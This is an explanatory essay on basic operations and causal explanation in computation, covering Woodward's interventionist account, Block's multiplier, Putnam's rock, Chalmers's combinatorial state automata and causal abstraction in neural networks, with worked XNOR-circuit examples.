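# Basic operations and the causal explanation of computers and neural networks

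## Interventions, algorithms and what it means for a machine to compute

An operation is basic when an explanation does not break it down into smaller steps. Adding two digits is one step in a description of how a program multiplies, but in a description of the chip it is the work of a whole circuit. Which operations count as basic is a question for philosophers of computation, who ask what it takes for a physical thing to compute, and a practical question for researchers who study artificial neural networks. These researchers have to work out what procedure a network follows to produce an answer, because nobody wrote that procedure down. The philosopher James Woodward's influential account of causal explanation gives their inquiry a clear form. On this account, to explain why a machine did what it did is to say what would have happened if something inside it had been different.

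### The function, the algorithm and the machine

Suppose a machine returns 30 when given 6 and 5, 21 when given 7 and 3, and so on. The function it computes is this pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever steps produce the result. Its algorithm is the step-by-step procedure that leads from input to output, built from basic operations that are not broken down any further. The machine itself is the physical device, with its wires and voltages.

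Many algorithms can compute the same function. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), the philosopher Ned Block describes a program that multiplies m by n using three registers, or storage places, called M, N and A. The program puts 0 in A and checks whether N contains 0. If not, it subtracts 1 from N, adds m to A and checks N again. When N reaches 0, the program halts with the answer in A. For 6 times 5, A holds 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and finally 30. The program breaks multiplication down into addition, subtraction of 1, setting a register to 0 and checking a register for 0. These operations may break down further or be the bottom level, depending on how the machine performs them.

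Egyptian scribes multiplied in another way, by doubling. To multiply 6 by 5, a scribe would write 6, 12 and 24 beside 1, 2 and 4, note that 5 is 4 plus 1, and add the two matching entries, 24 and 6.

The two procedures give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers, so comparing their inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them, but changing a value partway through can. If the 12 in Block's answer register is changed to 13, three more additions of 6 follow and the program ends with 31. If the scribe's 12 is changed to 13, its double becomes 26 and the total is 32. Block's own example is a pair of multipliers that accept and return decimal numbers. One converts the numbers to binary, multiplies them and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. Block denies that the two are computationally equivalent, despite their identical inputs and outputs.

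The same algorithm can also run on very different machines. An AND gate, a device that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, can consist of switches and an electromagnet. Block also draws one made of animals. When two mice come into view together, a cat strains hard enough at its leash to lift a gate, and a third mouse gets to its cheese. Block considers the two AND gates computationally equivalent and leaves the question of how each one works inside to another science.

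David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the representations and processes it uses to solve it, and their physical realisation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies these levels to AI systems. Despite its name, Marr's "computational" level concerns the problem and its ideal solution rather than the steps. For an AI system, analysis at that level naturally starts with the training objective, which the designers chose and understand well. But the objective doesn't specify the steps the system uses, just as a multiplication table gives products without specifying how to calculate them.

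### What counts as an intervention

Woodward builds a theory of causation on tests like changing the 12 to a 13 and watching the result. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of E's values.

*Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) uses a barometer to illustrate why that definition needs the notion of an intervention. Changes in atmospheric pressure cause both the barometer's reading and the storm, so the reading predicts the storm even though neither causes the other. Picking a reading at random, moving the dial there and nailing it in place does not affect the weather. Lowering the air pressure would change both the reading and the storm, so it would not show whether the reading affects the storm.

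Woodward therefore puts conditions on an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four for an intervention on X meant to show whether X causes Y. Let X be whether a patient takes a drug and Y be whether the patient recovers.

- The intervention alone determines X. Whatever usually settles who takes the drug, such as a doctor's judgement, no longer has any influence.
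- The intervention reaches Y only through X. Telling patients that they are in the treatment group breaks this condition if hope by itself speeds recovery.
- Whatever brings the intervention about does not also affect Y by another route. An experimenter who treats the patients who were healthiest to begin with breaks this one.
- The intervention leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from those on the path that runs through X. If the drug works by killing a bacterium, the bacterium's death is on that path and does no harm to the experiment.

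A natural process that meets the conditions counts as an intervention, even without a human experimenter. A causal claim can also be true when it refers to an intervention that nobody could carry out in practice.

It must also make sense to change X, a requirement that matters a great deal for computers. Woodward imagines a variable "animal" with the values trout, kitten and raven. Each value is perfectly clear, but there is no coherent idea of what it would be to turn a raven into a kitten. The variable therefore has no well-defined intervention, and there is no way, even in principle, to control anything else by changing it.

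An explanation, then, answers what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. When the pressure of a gas in a rigid container rises, the gas law, together with the new temperature and the fixed volume, shows that the pressure had to rise. It also shows what the pressure would have been at another temperature or in a larger container, and Woodward holds that this second piece of information makes the derivation an explanation. By contrast, birth control pills do not explain why a man who takes them does not get pregnant, because he would not have got pregnant without them either. This is so even though his case follows from the true generalisation that no man who takes the pills gets pregnant.

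Critics have objected that the account is circular, since an intervention is itself a kind of cause. Woodward replies that recognising an intervention on X requires causal knowledge about what sets X and what else affects Y, but not knowledge of whether X causes Y. According to the review of Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this reply is convincing as a defence of a method for testing causal claims, but not of a theory of what such claims mean. That may be right, but explaining a machine requires only the method, because the aim is to find out which parts depend on which, and this can be done without reducing causation to something else.

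### A circuit as a causal model

To apply any of this to a computation, one needs a description of the computation on which interventions are possible. A causal model supplies it: a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a small circuit as their example. It has four inputs, A1 to A4, each of which is 0 or 1, and three XNOR gates. An XNOR gate gives 1 when its two inputs agree and 0 when they differ. The rules are:

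B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)

B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)

C = XNOR(B1, B2)

Psychologists use a task with this structure to test abstract thought in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects, where the objects in each pair are either the same or different, and has to judge whether both pairs have the same relation.

Because no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, the inputs determine all the other variables. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), A1 and A2 are equal, so B1 is 1. A3 and A4 differ, so B2 is 0. B1 and B2 therefore differ, and C is 0. If we intervene only on B1 and set it to 0, it no longer depends on A1 and A2, which both remain 1. B2 is still 0, so B1 and B2 are now equal and C becomes 1.

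| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A1 set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

So B1 is a cause of C. One can explain the original output by saying that the first pair matched and the second did not, and that the output would have been 1 if the circuit had registered a mismatch in the first pair too. In the last row of the table, the output is also 1, but there the intervention changes an input, and B1 changes as a result.

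Formally, the intervention replaces the rule B1 = XNOR(A1, A2) with B1 = 0 and keeps every other rule, which is how the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines interventions. On paper, this automatically satisfies Woodward's conditions, because rewriting one rule doesn't change the others. In a physical circuit, an engineer has to check that the conditions hold. If forcing B1's wire to 0 also drains the power from the gate for B2, the engineer has not intervened on B1 alone.

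An intervention can also replace one rule with another. Geiger and colleagues mention changing the XNOR gate for B2 into an AND gate. This makes no difference on the input above, where A3 is 0 and A4 is 1, because both gates give 0. If A3 and A4 were both 0, the XNOR gate would give 1 and the AND gate 0. Geiger and colleagues allow very general changes of this sort, but they require a set of interventions to behave as simple settings of variables do. For example, changing two different variables must give the same result in either order.

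The circuit also shows why an input-output table is not enough to establish how a machine computes its output. C is 1 exactly when the number of 1s among the four inputs is even. A second circuit that compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4, and then compares the results, has the same output on all sixteen possible inputs. Interventions distinguish the two circuits. Fixing B1 in the original circuit stops changes to A1 and A2 from affecting the output, while changes to A3 and A4 still affect it. Fixing any single gate in the second circuit does not have this effect.

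More familiar computations fit the same format. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its variables can be the cells of the tape, and an intervention fixes a cell at some symbol and prevents the machine from rewriting it. In Block's multiplier, the variables can be the contents of the registers at each moment. Geiger and colleagues maintain that anyone who offers a computational explanation commits, at least implicitly, to some causal reading of this kind. They acknowledge that some philosophers deny that computational explanation is causal.

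### What a theory of implementation has to settle

So far the circuit is a mathematical object. Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out, and the mathematical theory of computation does not define that relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) introduces the problem by asking what a computer has that a rock lacks. It is not enough that a program can describe the computer's behaviour, because scientists also simulate rivers and planetary systems on computers, and it does not follow that rivers compute.

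A theory of implementation must settle whether a system computes and, if so, which computation it performs. The second question needs an answer even for a single gate. Block describes a device whose inputs and output are always at either 4 volts or 7 volts. The output is at 4 volts when both inputs are, and at 7 volts otherwise. If 4 volts stands for 1 and 7 volts for 0, the device is an AND gate. If 4 volts stands for 0 and 7 volts for 1, the same device is an OR gate, and nothing physical distinguishes the two descriptions.

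### Neural networks and the thesis

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers, and each unit has a number, its activation, for any given input. The first layer holds the input. Each unit in a later layer multiplies activations from the layer before by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good enough. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that it implements the XNOR circuit. Its first two hidden units (units between input and output) compute ReLU(A1 − A2) and ReLU(A2 − A1). When A1 and A2 are both 1, both activations are 0. When A3 is 0 and A4 is 1, the corresponding two units for A3 and A4 have activations 0 and 1. No single unit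 has B1 as its activation, because B1 corresponds to whether the first two activations are equal.

A network is therefore a causal model, with a variable for every unit. It is also unusually easy to study because researchers can read and reset every activation, which no one can do with a brain. But the individual units may be the wrong variables for stating the algorithm. Woodward observes, in a paper on variable choice, that many methods of causal inference give different results for the same system depending on the variables used, and argues that some choices are better than others. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* connects this choice to when an intervention is well defined. Geiger and colleagues point out that the same system can be divided into different sets of variables, depending on which "primitive operations", or changes an investigator may make to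 the system, are allowed. One could go further and hold that the operations the machine itself performs should determine which changes are allowed.

The following thesis is reconstructed from these premises, which come from separate works, and no single work states it. To explain a machine's output causally by the algorithm it runs, we have to say what the output would have been if some step or intermediate value of that algorithm had been different. Such a change is well defined only once we have specified which operations the machine performs as single steps.

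## Explaining a computer by matching its states to a formal structure

One well-known way to say what a machine computes is to match its states to those of a formal machine, without mentioning basic operations. For example, a traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A formal machine with three states can go through them in the same order. If we pair each lamp with one of those states, the lamps always change as the formal rule prescribes. On a matching account, this pairing makes the traffic light an implementation of the formal machine. Nobody has to say which steps the traffic light takes, or what one could change inside it.

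Paul Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, defends the simple mapping account, the barest version of this approach. It holds that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping pairs its actual physical states with the computation's states, so that the physical transitions follow the formal ones. Schweizer likes the account's neutrality, because engineers model parking ticket dispensers as formal machines whenever that is useful, without looking at the internal causes. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out another attraction of explaining implementation by a structure-preserving mapping, which is that the mapping's existence does not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.

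### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that such mappings are far too easy to find. His proof begins with finite-state automata that have no inputs. Such an automaton has a finite list of states and a rule that determines which state follows each one. For example, an automaton might have two states, A and B, and alternate between them.

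Now take a rock over four minutes. Its total state at any moment includes every physical detail, down to the motion of its atoms. Putnam argues that no total state ever recurs, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock keep acting on the rock. Call the set of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute r1, and the sets for the next three minutes r2, r3 and r4. Since no total state recurs, these sets do not overlap. Let "a" mean being in any state in r1 or r3, and let "b" mean being in any state in r2 or r4. Then pair a with A and b with B.

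| Minute | Set of total states | Grouped state | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | a | A |
| 2 | r2 | b | B |
| 3 | r3 | a | A |
| 4 | r4 | b | B |

The rock goes through a, b, a, b while the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, so on the simple mapping account the rock implements the automaton. The same method works for other objects and other sequences of states. If an automaton goes from A to B to C and then stays in C, we can group r3 and r4 together as C, and the same rock implements that automaton during the same four minutes. Putnam's own version uses seven one-minute intervals, starting at 12:00. He concludes that every ordinary open system implements every automaton without inputs.

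Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar conclusion with a less formal argument. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall had the same structure as the program. He added that if the wall was big enough, it was running every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle did not identify the pattern, and Sprevak notes that a reader might reasonably ask him to. Putnam's proof is harder to dismiss because it constructs the pairing.

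These arguments are called triviality results because they conclude that, on some account of computation, nearly every system implements nearly every computation. They were aimed at theories that explain the mind by the brain's computations. If a brain computes only in the sense that a wall does, saying what it computes doesn't explain thought. The same problem arises in explaining a machine. Suppose we try to explain why the rock was in b during the second minute by saying that it had been in a, and that A leads to B. This doesn't explain it, because "b" is only a label for whatever total states the rock had in the second and fourth minutes. The same labels would have fitted if the rock had gone through quite different states.

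Schweizer accepts the result and regards computational descriptions as conventions that people adopt when they are useful. They are useful for a desktop computer but hardly ever for a stone. Most replies to Putnam and Searle instead add conditions that a mapping has to meet.

### Chalmers's reply

The philosopher David Chalmers has given the best-known reply. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), he argues that a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), he tests that idea against Putnam's proof. His objection concerns the transitions between the grouped states. He does not object that the states themselves are unnatural, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states.

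In Putnam's construction, b followed a each time a actually occurred. Chalmers also requires that the system would go on to b however it came to be in a. The rock does not meet this condition, because if a lorry had driven past during the second minute, the rock might have entered a total state that belongs to neither group. Putnam argues that a determines b, but his argument uses information about everything that acts on the rock during the second minute. Chalmers considers this illegitimate, since the state in the first minute is supposed to fix what comes next.

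The condition also covers transitions that never occur. If an automaton's rules include a transition from C to D, the system must have a physical state that counts as C and that would lead to one that counts as D. A rock that has gone through a, b, a, b matches only a trace, the sequence of states in one run. In response, Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* for a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton as it executes a program. That may be enough for Bishop's dispute with Chalmers about the mind, but it is not enough for an interventionist causal explanation, because a trace contains no information about what would have happened otherwise.

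Putnam anticipated that critics would appeal to counterfactuals. He objected that counterfactuals depend on how similar one possible world is to another, a notion vaguer than implementation itself. But he was discussing the claim that the system would not have gone into b if it had not been in a. Chalmers needs only the claim that the system goes into b in all or most situations in which it is in a, and this requires no ranking of possible worlds.

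Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument. Suppose that an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a long sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The dial could be marks on a rock. Suppose also that an automaton has states A and B, which alternate, and states C and D, which alternate separately. The clock's successive states can count as A, B, A, B and so on when the dial is at 1, and as C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Every transition is now reliable, including those that never occur, because the clock would have run through C and D if the dial had been at 2. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton without inputs, provided the clock's sequence is long enough to cover the final step. Chalmers concludes that such automata have too little structure to describe anything interesting.

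An automaton with inputs is harder to implement. Its rule gives a new state and an output for each combination of state and input, so the same state can lead to different successors. A clock that runs the same way whatever the input cannot implement such a rule. Putnam conceded that a rock cannot either, since a system must at least have the right inputs and outputs. He claimed instead that any system with the right outputs for each input implements every automaton with that input-output behaviour.

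Chalmers compares two automata to show how much this would still allow. One outputs 0 whatever it receives. The other carries out a long calculation to find out whether a number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. Putnam's mapping fails to make a simple zero-producing device a prime tester, because it covers only the inputs that the device actually received. Chalmers gets around this by adding a memory that records every input, so that each sequence of inputs leaves the device in a different state. Each of these states can then count as whatever state the prime tester would have reached after the same inputs. He also adds a dial to cover any remaining states, so that all the required transitions hold. The device now implements the prime tester, although it never does any arithmetic. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive, but admits that his definition allows it as long as automata have states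 without parts.

He therefore introduces the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of values, one for each part. In Block's multiplication program, for example, the parts could be the registers. Each part has a rule that determines its next value from the previous values of the parts and the inputs. In an implementation, each part of the automaton corresponds to a separate physical region, and the rules must hold for every combination of values.

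Keeping a record of inputs in each region no longer works. Suppose the next value of part 1 should depend on the current value of part 2. If region 1 only adds the latest input to its own record, changing the contents of region 2 does not affect region 1, so the rule fails. Chalmers is already relying here on something very like an intervention on region 2.

An imitation could avoid this if every region recorded the contents of all the regions at every step. But with three regions, each record would triple in length at each step, reaching about 5 × 10^47 times its original length after 100 steps. Chalmers concludes that no realistic system could be a false implementation of this kind. A wall is also unlikely to meet the conditions by chance, because an automaton with 1,000 parts and ten possible values for each has 10^1000 possible states, and the wall would have to behave correctly from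 every one of them.

So Chalmers's conditions exclude Putnam's rock, the clock with its dial, the device with a single memory and, almost certainly, Searle's wall. They still allow one object to implement several computations. Everything implements an automaton with only one state, and a desktop computer implements many programs at once. Chalmers accepts this and says that there is no canonical mapping from an object to "the" computation it performs, but he holds that whether an object implements a given computation is an objective question.

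Searle allowed that a definition based on causal relations among program states could probably rule out the conclusion that the wall runs WordStar. His deeper complaint was that 0s and 1s are not physical features, so somebody has to assign them. Block's gate, with its 4 and 7 volts, is an example. On Chalmers's definition, it objectively implements both AND and OR, each under a different pairing of voltages with 0s and 1s. But the definition does not decide which of the two functions the gate has in a larger machine.

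### What the critics say is missing

Several critics doubt that these conditions are enough. Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account is not general enough, leaves key relations unclear and does not block the triviality arguments. Curtis Brown suggests that finite combinatorial automata without inputs have trivial implementations much like those Chalmers introduced combinatorial automata to avoid. In *When Physical Systems Realize Functions* (1999), Scheutz argues that no account based on state-to-state correspondence, combined with standard notions of computation, can overcome Putnam's theorem. He proposes instead to start from physical theories and ask which functions a system realises.

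Chalmers had already conceded part of this. He accepts that the systems with exploding records meet his definition, but thinks they should not. He suggests that the definition could also require a uniform causal mechanism behind each formal transition, instead of a mix of different ones, or require the matched states to be causally relevant to what the system does. He sees no obvious way to spell out either requirement and leaves this as a challenge for others. The explosion also offers little protection when a computation has only a few steps, since the records have no time to grow. A modern theorem shows that neural networks raise a similar problem if the mapping is unrestricted.

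Brown also argues that a combinatorial automaton can perform any computation in a single step, because the rule for a part can be any function of the whole previous state, and that such automata do not represent algorithms clearly. One automaton can reach 30 from 6 and 5 by repeated addition, as Block's program does. Another can have 6 and 5 in two of its parts and 30 in a third at the next step. Both are valid automata, and nothing in the formalism makes addition a more suitable basic operation than multiplication.

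Chalmers has a partial answer. In many computations the rule for each part involves only a few neighbouring parts, and he says that one can then require the physical parts to depend on each other in the same restricted way. This rules out a one-step multiplier as an implementation of Block's program, but it does not determine which rules are simple enough to be steps. When he applies his account to Turing machines, Chalmers asks whether writing a symbol and moving the head count as one transition or two. He calls such decisions arbitrary and says little depends on them. This seems right if the aim is to show that not everything computes everything, but less convincing as part of explaining an output by what would have happened otherwise, because if writing and moving are a single transition, there is no point between them at which one could change the symbol.

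Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, agrees with Chalmers that implementation is causal, but thinks that a formal automaton leaves out too much of the causal structure of real computers. He imagines a Turing machine of steel and rubber that reads T or F on a paper tape and replaces it with the other letter. Its head is so worn that it tears the tape, and no letter appears. The corresponding combinatorial automaton has values for the head and for the squares of the tape, but none for wear, so nobody could use it to predict the failure. Miłkowski also describes a Linux laptop that emulates an old Macintosh running WordPerfect. Describing the laptop as a Macintosh leaves out the emulator, which can break and which a real Macintosh doesn't have.

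Miłkowski argues that failures matter because researchers use them to find out how a system works. Neuroscientists learn from brain lesions. Psychologists measure reaction times, partly to decide whether a mental process runs in parallel or in sequence, since both kinds of process can compute the same function. But a step of a standard Turing machine has no duration. Miłkowski prefers abstract state machines, which can describe an algorithm at any chosen level of detail, to combinatorial automata, but he thinks they also omit what determines processing speed in the hardware. A result in *Causal vs. Computational Complexity?* (Scheutz 2001) supports the general point. Under Scheutz's proposed definition of implementation, systems whose steps match can count as implementing the same computation even when their structures differ, so computational complexity is not a reliable measure of causal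 complexity.

Miłkowski's alternative belongs to the mechanistic approach, which explains what a system can do by its parts and their activities. He asks for a description that an engineer could use to build the computer. It includes a specification of the computation and a blueprint of the mechanism at three levels: the lowest-level components, the interacting parts they form, and the wider setting in which the mechanism works. Researchers must identify the parts from the level below, without relying on their computational roles. This excludes Putnam's groupings, because nothing at the lower level corresponds to "r1 or r3". The causal model also includes interventions that make the machine malfunction. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* reports that many philosophers have recently settled on a mechanistic account, although Shagrir himself argues that computing depends on what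 a system's states represent. Michael Rescorla's *Computational Implementation* (2016) offers another alternative to the approach of Chalmers and Putnam.

Chalmers could accept much of what Miłkowski says. He allows explanations to mention neural or electronic details, and holds that they matter for behaviour because of the causal roles they give the parts. He also recognises that a machine can implement one program by implementing another, which fits the laptop and its emulator. An engineer could even add the wear of the head to the automaton as another part. But only knowledge of what affects what in the machine would justify including the wear and leaving out, say, a sticker peeling off the case.

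Schweizer makes the opposite objection, that any causal requirement is too strict. Someone can carry out a Turing machine's program with pencil and paper, redrawing the tape after each step. One drawing does not cause the next, yet the series is a computation, and Schweizer says we can recognise it as one without knowing what caused it. Years earlier, Chalmers had answered a similar point by arguing that a person who follows a program by hand carries the causal influence from one set of marks to the next, so if the earlier marks had been different, the later ones would have been too. This answer is good as long as the system includes the person. The finished sheet alone is only a trace, which the person could have copied from a book.

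Frances Egan instead doubts that explanation needs such a demanding definition. She argues that computational models of cognition typically do not meet Chalmers's conditions, and that deviant implementations do not make computational explanations trivial. Her view is plausible when a scientist already has a well-supported interpretation of the system, but less helpful when the scientist must choose among several.

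### One device, two correct descriptions

Chalmers's account is causal and differs from Woodward's in degree. An automaton with separate parts and a rule for each is close to a causal model, and its rules must hold for every combination of values, including those where only one part has changed. The account leaves open how to divide the system into parts, because a system implements an automaton as long as some suitable division and some mapping exist.

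Chalmers requires each part of a system's state to occupy its own region. If a part could be any feature of the total state, any system that implemented the version of an automaton with undivided states would also implement the version with parts, and the extra structure would be lost. But he suspects that the requirement is too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves data around, so a single program variable can be in different places at different times. He suggests either a looser condition of independence or a two-stage definition that uses a more complex automaton as an intermediate step, and leaves open how far one can relax the requirement.

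Even separate regions do not always determine which formal structure a device implements. The XNOR circuit described earlier compares A1 with A2 and A3 with A4, while its rival compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4. Chalmers's conditions can distinguish these two circuits, because the wires for B1 and B2 do not show whether A1 agreed with A3. But a third device could store the four inputs in four memory cells and use a single component to output 1 if the cells contain an even number of 1s.

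Cells 1 and 2 can be grouped as one part, which has the value 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ, and cells 3 and 4 can be grouped in the same way. The rules of the original circuit then hold for every combination of values, so the device implements it. If cell 1 is instead paired with cell 3, and cell 2 with cell 4, the rules of the rival circuit also hold. Under both groupings, the parts occupy separate regions and the counterfactuals are true. Shagrir argues more generally in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories designed to block universal implementation still allow a single system to implement different complex automata at the same time.

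Suppose the cells contain 1, 1, 0 and 1, so the output is 0, and someone asks what would have happened if the first pair had differed. Changing either cell 1 or cell 2 would make the pair differ, and either change would make the output 1. On the original circuit's description, both changes do the same thing, which is to set B1 to 0. On the rival description they are different changes, since one affects the comparison of cells 1 and 3 and the other the comparison of cells 2 and 4. The existence of both correspondences does not tell us whether the device has two parts that we may change separately, or four, or which cells belong together. An engineer who knows that the last component takes in all four cells in one step would say that the device does not compare pairs.

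## Why an intervention on a computation presupposes basic operations

Programmers often intervene on running programs with a debugger, a tool for finding faults. They can stop a program between two instructions, overwrite a stored value and let the program continue. In Block's multiplier, changing the answer register from 12 to 13 partway through 6 times 5 gives 31. If a programmer instead holds the register at 13 throughout, the additions have no effect and the program ends with 13. Replacing the instruction "add 6" with "add 1" makes it end with 5. Each of these changes is well defined because Block's description lists the registers and the instructions.

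Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines holding variables fixed as a way of rewriting a program. The program runs on a Turing machine whose tape stores the values of many numerical variables. The rewrite adds instructions at the beginning that put the chosen values on the tape, and a check before every original instruction. If the machine is at a cell that belongs to a held variable, it carries out the instruction but leaves the cell unchanged. At any other cell, it follows the instruction as before. The original instructions can therefore read the held values but cannot overwrite them.

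Icard's example is a program about three neighbours. It starts with nobody in trouble and nobody helping, and has four instructions:

1. If Alf is in trouble and Cam is not on the way, Bea decides to help.
2. If Alf is in trouble and Bea is not on the way, Cam decides to help.
3. If Bea has decided to help, Bea sets off.
4. If Cam has decided to help, Cam sets off.

If Alf is in trouble, both neighbours set off. If we also hold "Bea is on the way" true from the start, Cam no longer decides to help and only Bea goes, even though Bea was going anyway. In an ordinary causal model like the XNOR circuit, fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. In the program, though, it matters because Cam looks for Bea at instruction 2, before Bea has set off. If a programmer makes "Bea is on the way" true just after instruction 2, Cam still goes. So we can't say what would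 have happened if Bea had been on the way without specifying between which instructions the change is made.

Icard also shows that no general method can decide, for every program, whether one variable directly affects another. A search through possible interventions will eventually find an effect if there is one, but may never end if there is none. This is not a problem for Woodward, because he requires that an intervention make sense, but not that anyone be able to carry it out or discover its result.

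### From explanation to operations

The central argument has four premises:

1. To explain an output causally, one has to say what it would have been under some intervention.
2. An intervention changes one thing and leaves everything else as it was, apart from the effects of that change.
3. What counts as one thing depends on the variables that describe the system.
4. The choice of variables depends on which changes count as single operations.

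A causal explanation of an output therefore depends on which changes count as single operations. Premises 1 and 2 are Woodward's, and his work on variable choice supports premise 3. Premise 4 comes from Geiger and colleagues, who credit the idea to the causality researchers Dominik Janzing and Sergio Garrido Mejia.

In premise 4, an operation is something an investigator does to the machine, such as fixing a register, whereas a basic operation is something the machine does, such as an addition. In a causal model, every variable has one rule, which is the step that produces its value, and the simplest intervention overrides exactly one rule. Choosing the steps therefore also determines which interventions count as single changes.

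In Block's multiplier, for example, addition is one step, so changing the result of an addition is one change. If we break addition down into adding digits and carrying, we can also prevent a single carry. Suppose the register holds 18 and the program adds 6. Without the carry, the result is 14 instead of 24, and the program ends with 20. If addition is a single step, there is no carry to prevent, and we can only say that the 24 became a 14.

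### One circuit, two sets of variables

Premise 4 is the least obvious of the four. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a second circuit, which has the same inputs as the XNOR circuit described earlier and always gives the same output. Its rules are:

D1 = XNOR(A1, A2)

D2 = XNOR(XNOR(A1, A2), XNOR(A3, A4))

C = D2

D2 computes the whole answer from the four inputs in one step, and C copies it. D1 compares the first pair of inputs, but no other variable depends on it. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), D1 is 1, while D2 and C are 0. Setting D1 to 0 leaves C at 0.

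In the original circuit, B1 also compares the first pair, so B1 and D1 always have the same value unless someone intervenes. Yet setting B1 to 0 on the same input changes C to 1. So if the circuit had registered a mismatch in the first pair, the output would have been different if B1 had registered it, but not if D1 had.

This would be unremarkable if the two sets of rules could only describe two different devices. But a translation, or reversible recoding, turns one into the other:

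B1 = D1

B2 = XNOR(D1, D2)

Each of the four possible pairs of values for D1 and D2 gives a different pair for B1 and B2, so the recoding loses no information, and D2 can be recovered as XNOR(B1, B2). B1 and B2 also follow the rules of the original circuit. D2 equals XNOR(D1, XNOR(A3, A4)), and applying XNOR with D1 a second time undoes the first, so B2 equals XNOR(A3, A4).

What does "set B1 to 0" mean in the recoded circuit? B1 is the same as D1, so D1 must become 0. But an intervention on B1 has to leave B2 alone, and B2 is XNOR(D1, D2). Once D1 is 0, XNOR(D1, D2) is the opposite of D2. To keep B2 equal to XNOR(A3, A4), D2 must therefore become XOR(A3, A4), which is 1 when A3 and A4 differ. So one change to B1 amounts to two coordinated changes: set D1 to 0, and replace the rule for D2 with XOR(A3, A4). (Geiger and colleagues print the value 1 for D1 at this point, but under their own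 recoding that would set B1 to 1.)

| Input (1, 1, 0, 1) | D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D1 set to 0, D2 left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B1 set to 0, B2 left alone | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The equations alone give no reason to call setting D1 the simple change and setting B1 the contrived one, because each changes one variable in its own set and two in the other. The second row of the table shows this for D1: setting D1 to 0 means setting B1 to 0 and also changing B2 from 0 to 1, which is exactly what it takes to keep the output the same.

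*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) gives a method for setting a new variable under any reversible recoding of a machine's variables. One lets the machine's rules produce the values of the original variables, translates these into the new variables, overwrites the chosen one, and translates back. In one example, a circuit computes AND but stores its two inputs as a point on a plane whose axes are tilted by 20 degrees. When both inputs are 1, the stored numbers are about 1.28 and 0.60. To change the stored copy of the first input to 0 and keep that of the second at 1, one has to change both numbers, to about 0.34 and 0.94, because changing only one would alter the copies of both inputs.

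### Which changes can go together

Premise 4 allows only some collections of changes. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues call a collection an intervention algebra if it obeys the two laws that govern ordinary settings of variables. First, changes to different variables have the same result in either order. Second, if two changes affect the same variable, the later one completely replaces the earlier one.

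Their example is a set of operations that each replace one digit of a number. Starting from 473, setting the tens digit to 0 and the units digit to 9 gives 409 in either order. Setting the tens digit to 0 and then to 5 is the same as setting it to 5. These operations all act on one number, yet they behave as if each digit were a separate variable. Flipping a binary variable breaks the second law, that a later operation on a variable replaces the earlier one, because two flips restore the original value instead of having the same effect as one.

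Geiger and colleagues prove that variables can be constructed from operations. Suppose we can sort some operations into groups, so that operations from different groups can be done in either order with the same result, and an operation always replaces an earlier one from its own group. We can then treat each group as a variable and each operation in it as one of the variable's values. In the example, the tens digit is the group of ten operations that set it. Ordinary programming has the same structure, since assigning a new value to a variable replaces its old one and leaves the other variables alone.

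Settings of B1 and B2 form an intervention algebra even in the recoded circuit, but the recipe for setting B1 must be refined to take account of the rules currently in force. If someone has already fixed B2 at 1, then setting B1 to 0 must keep B2 at 1, so D2 becomes a constant instead of XOR(A3, A4). Geiger and colleagues call a change that turns old rules into new ones an interventional.

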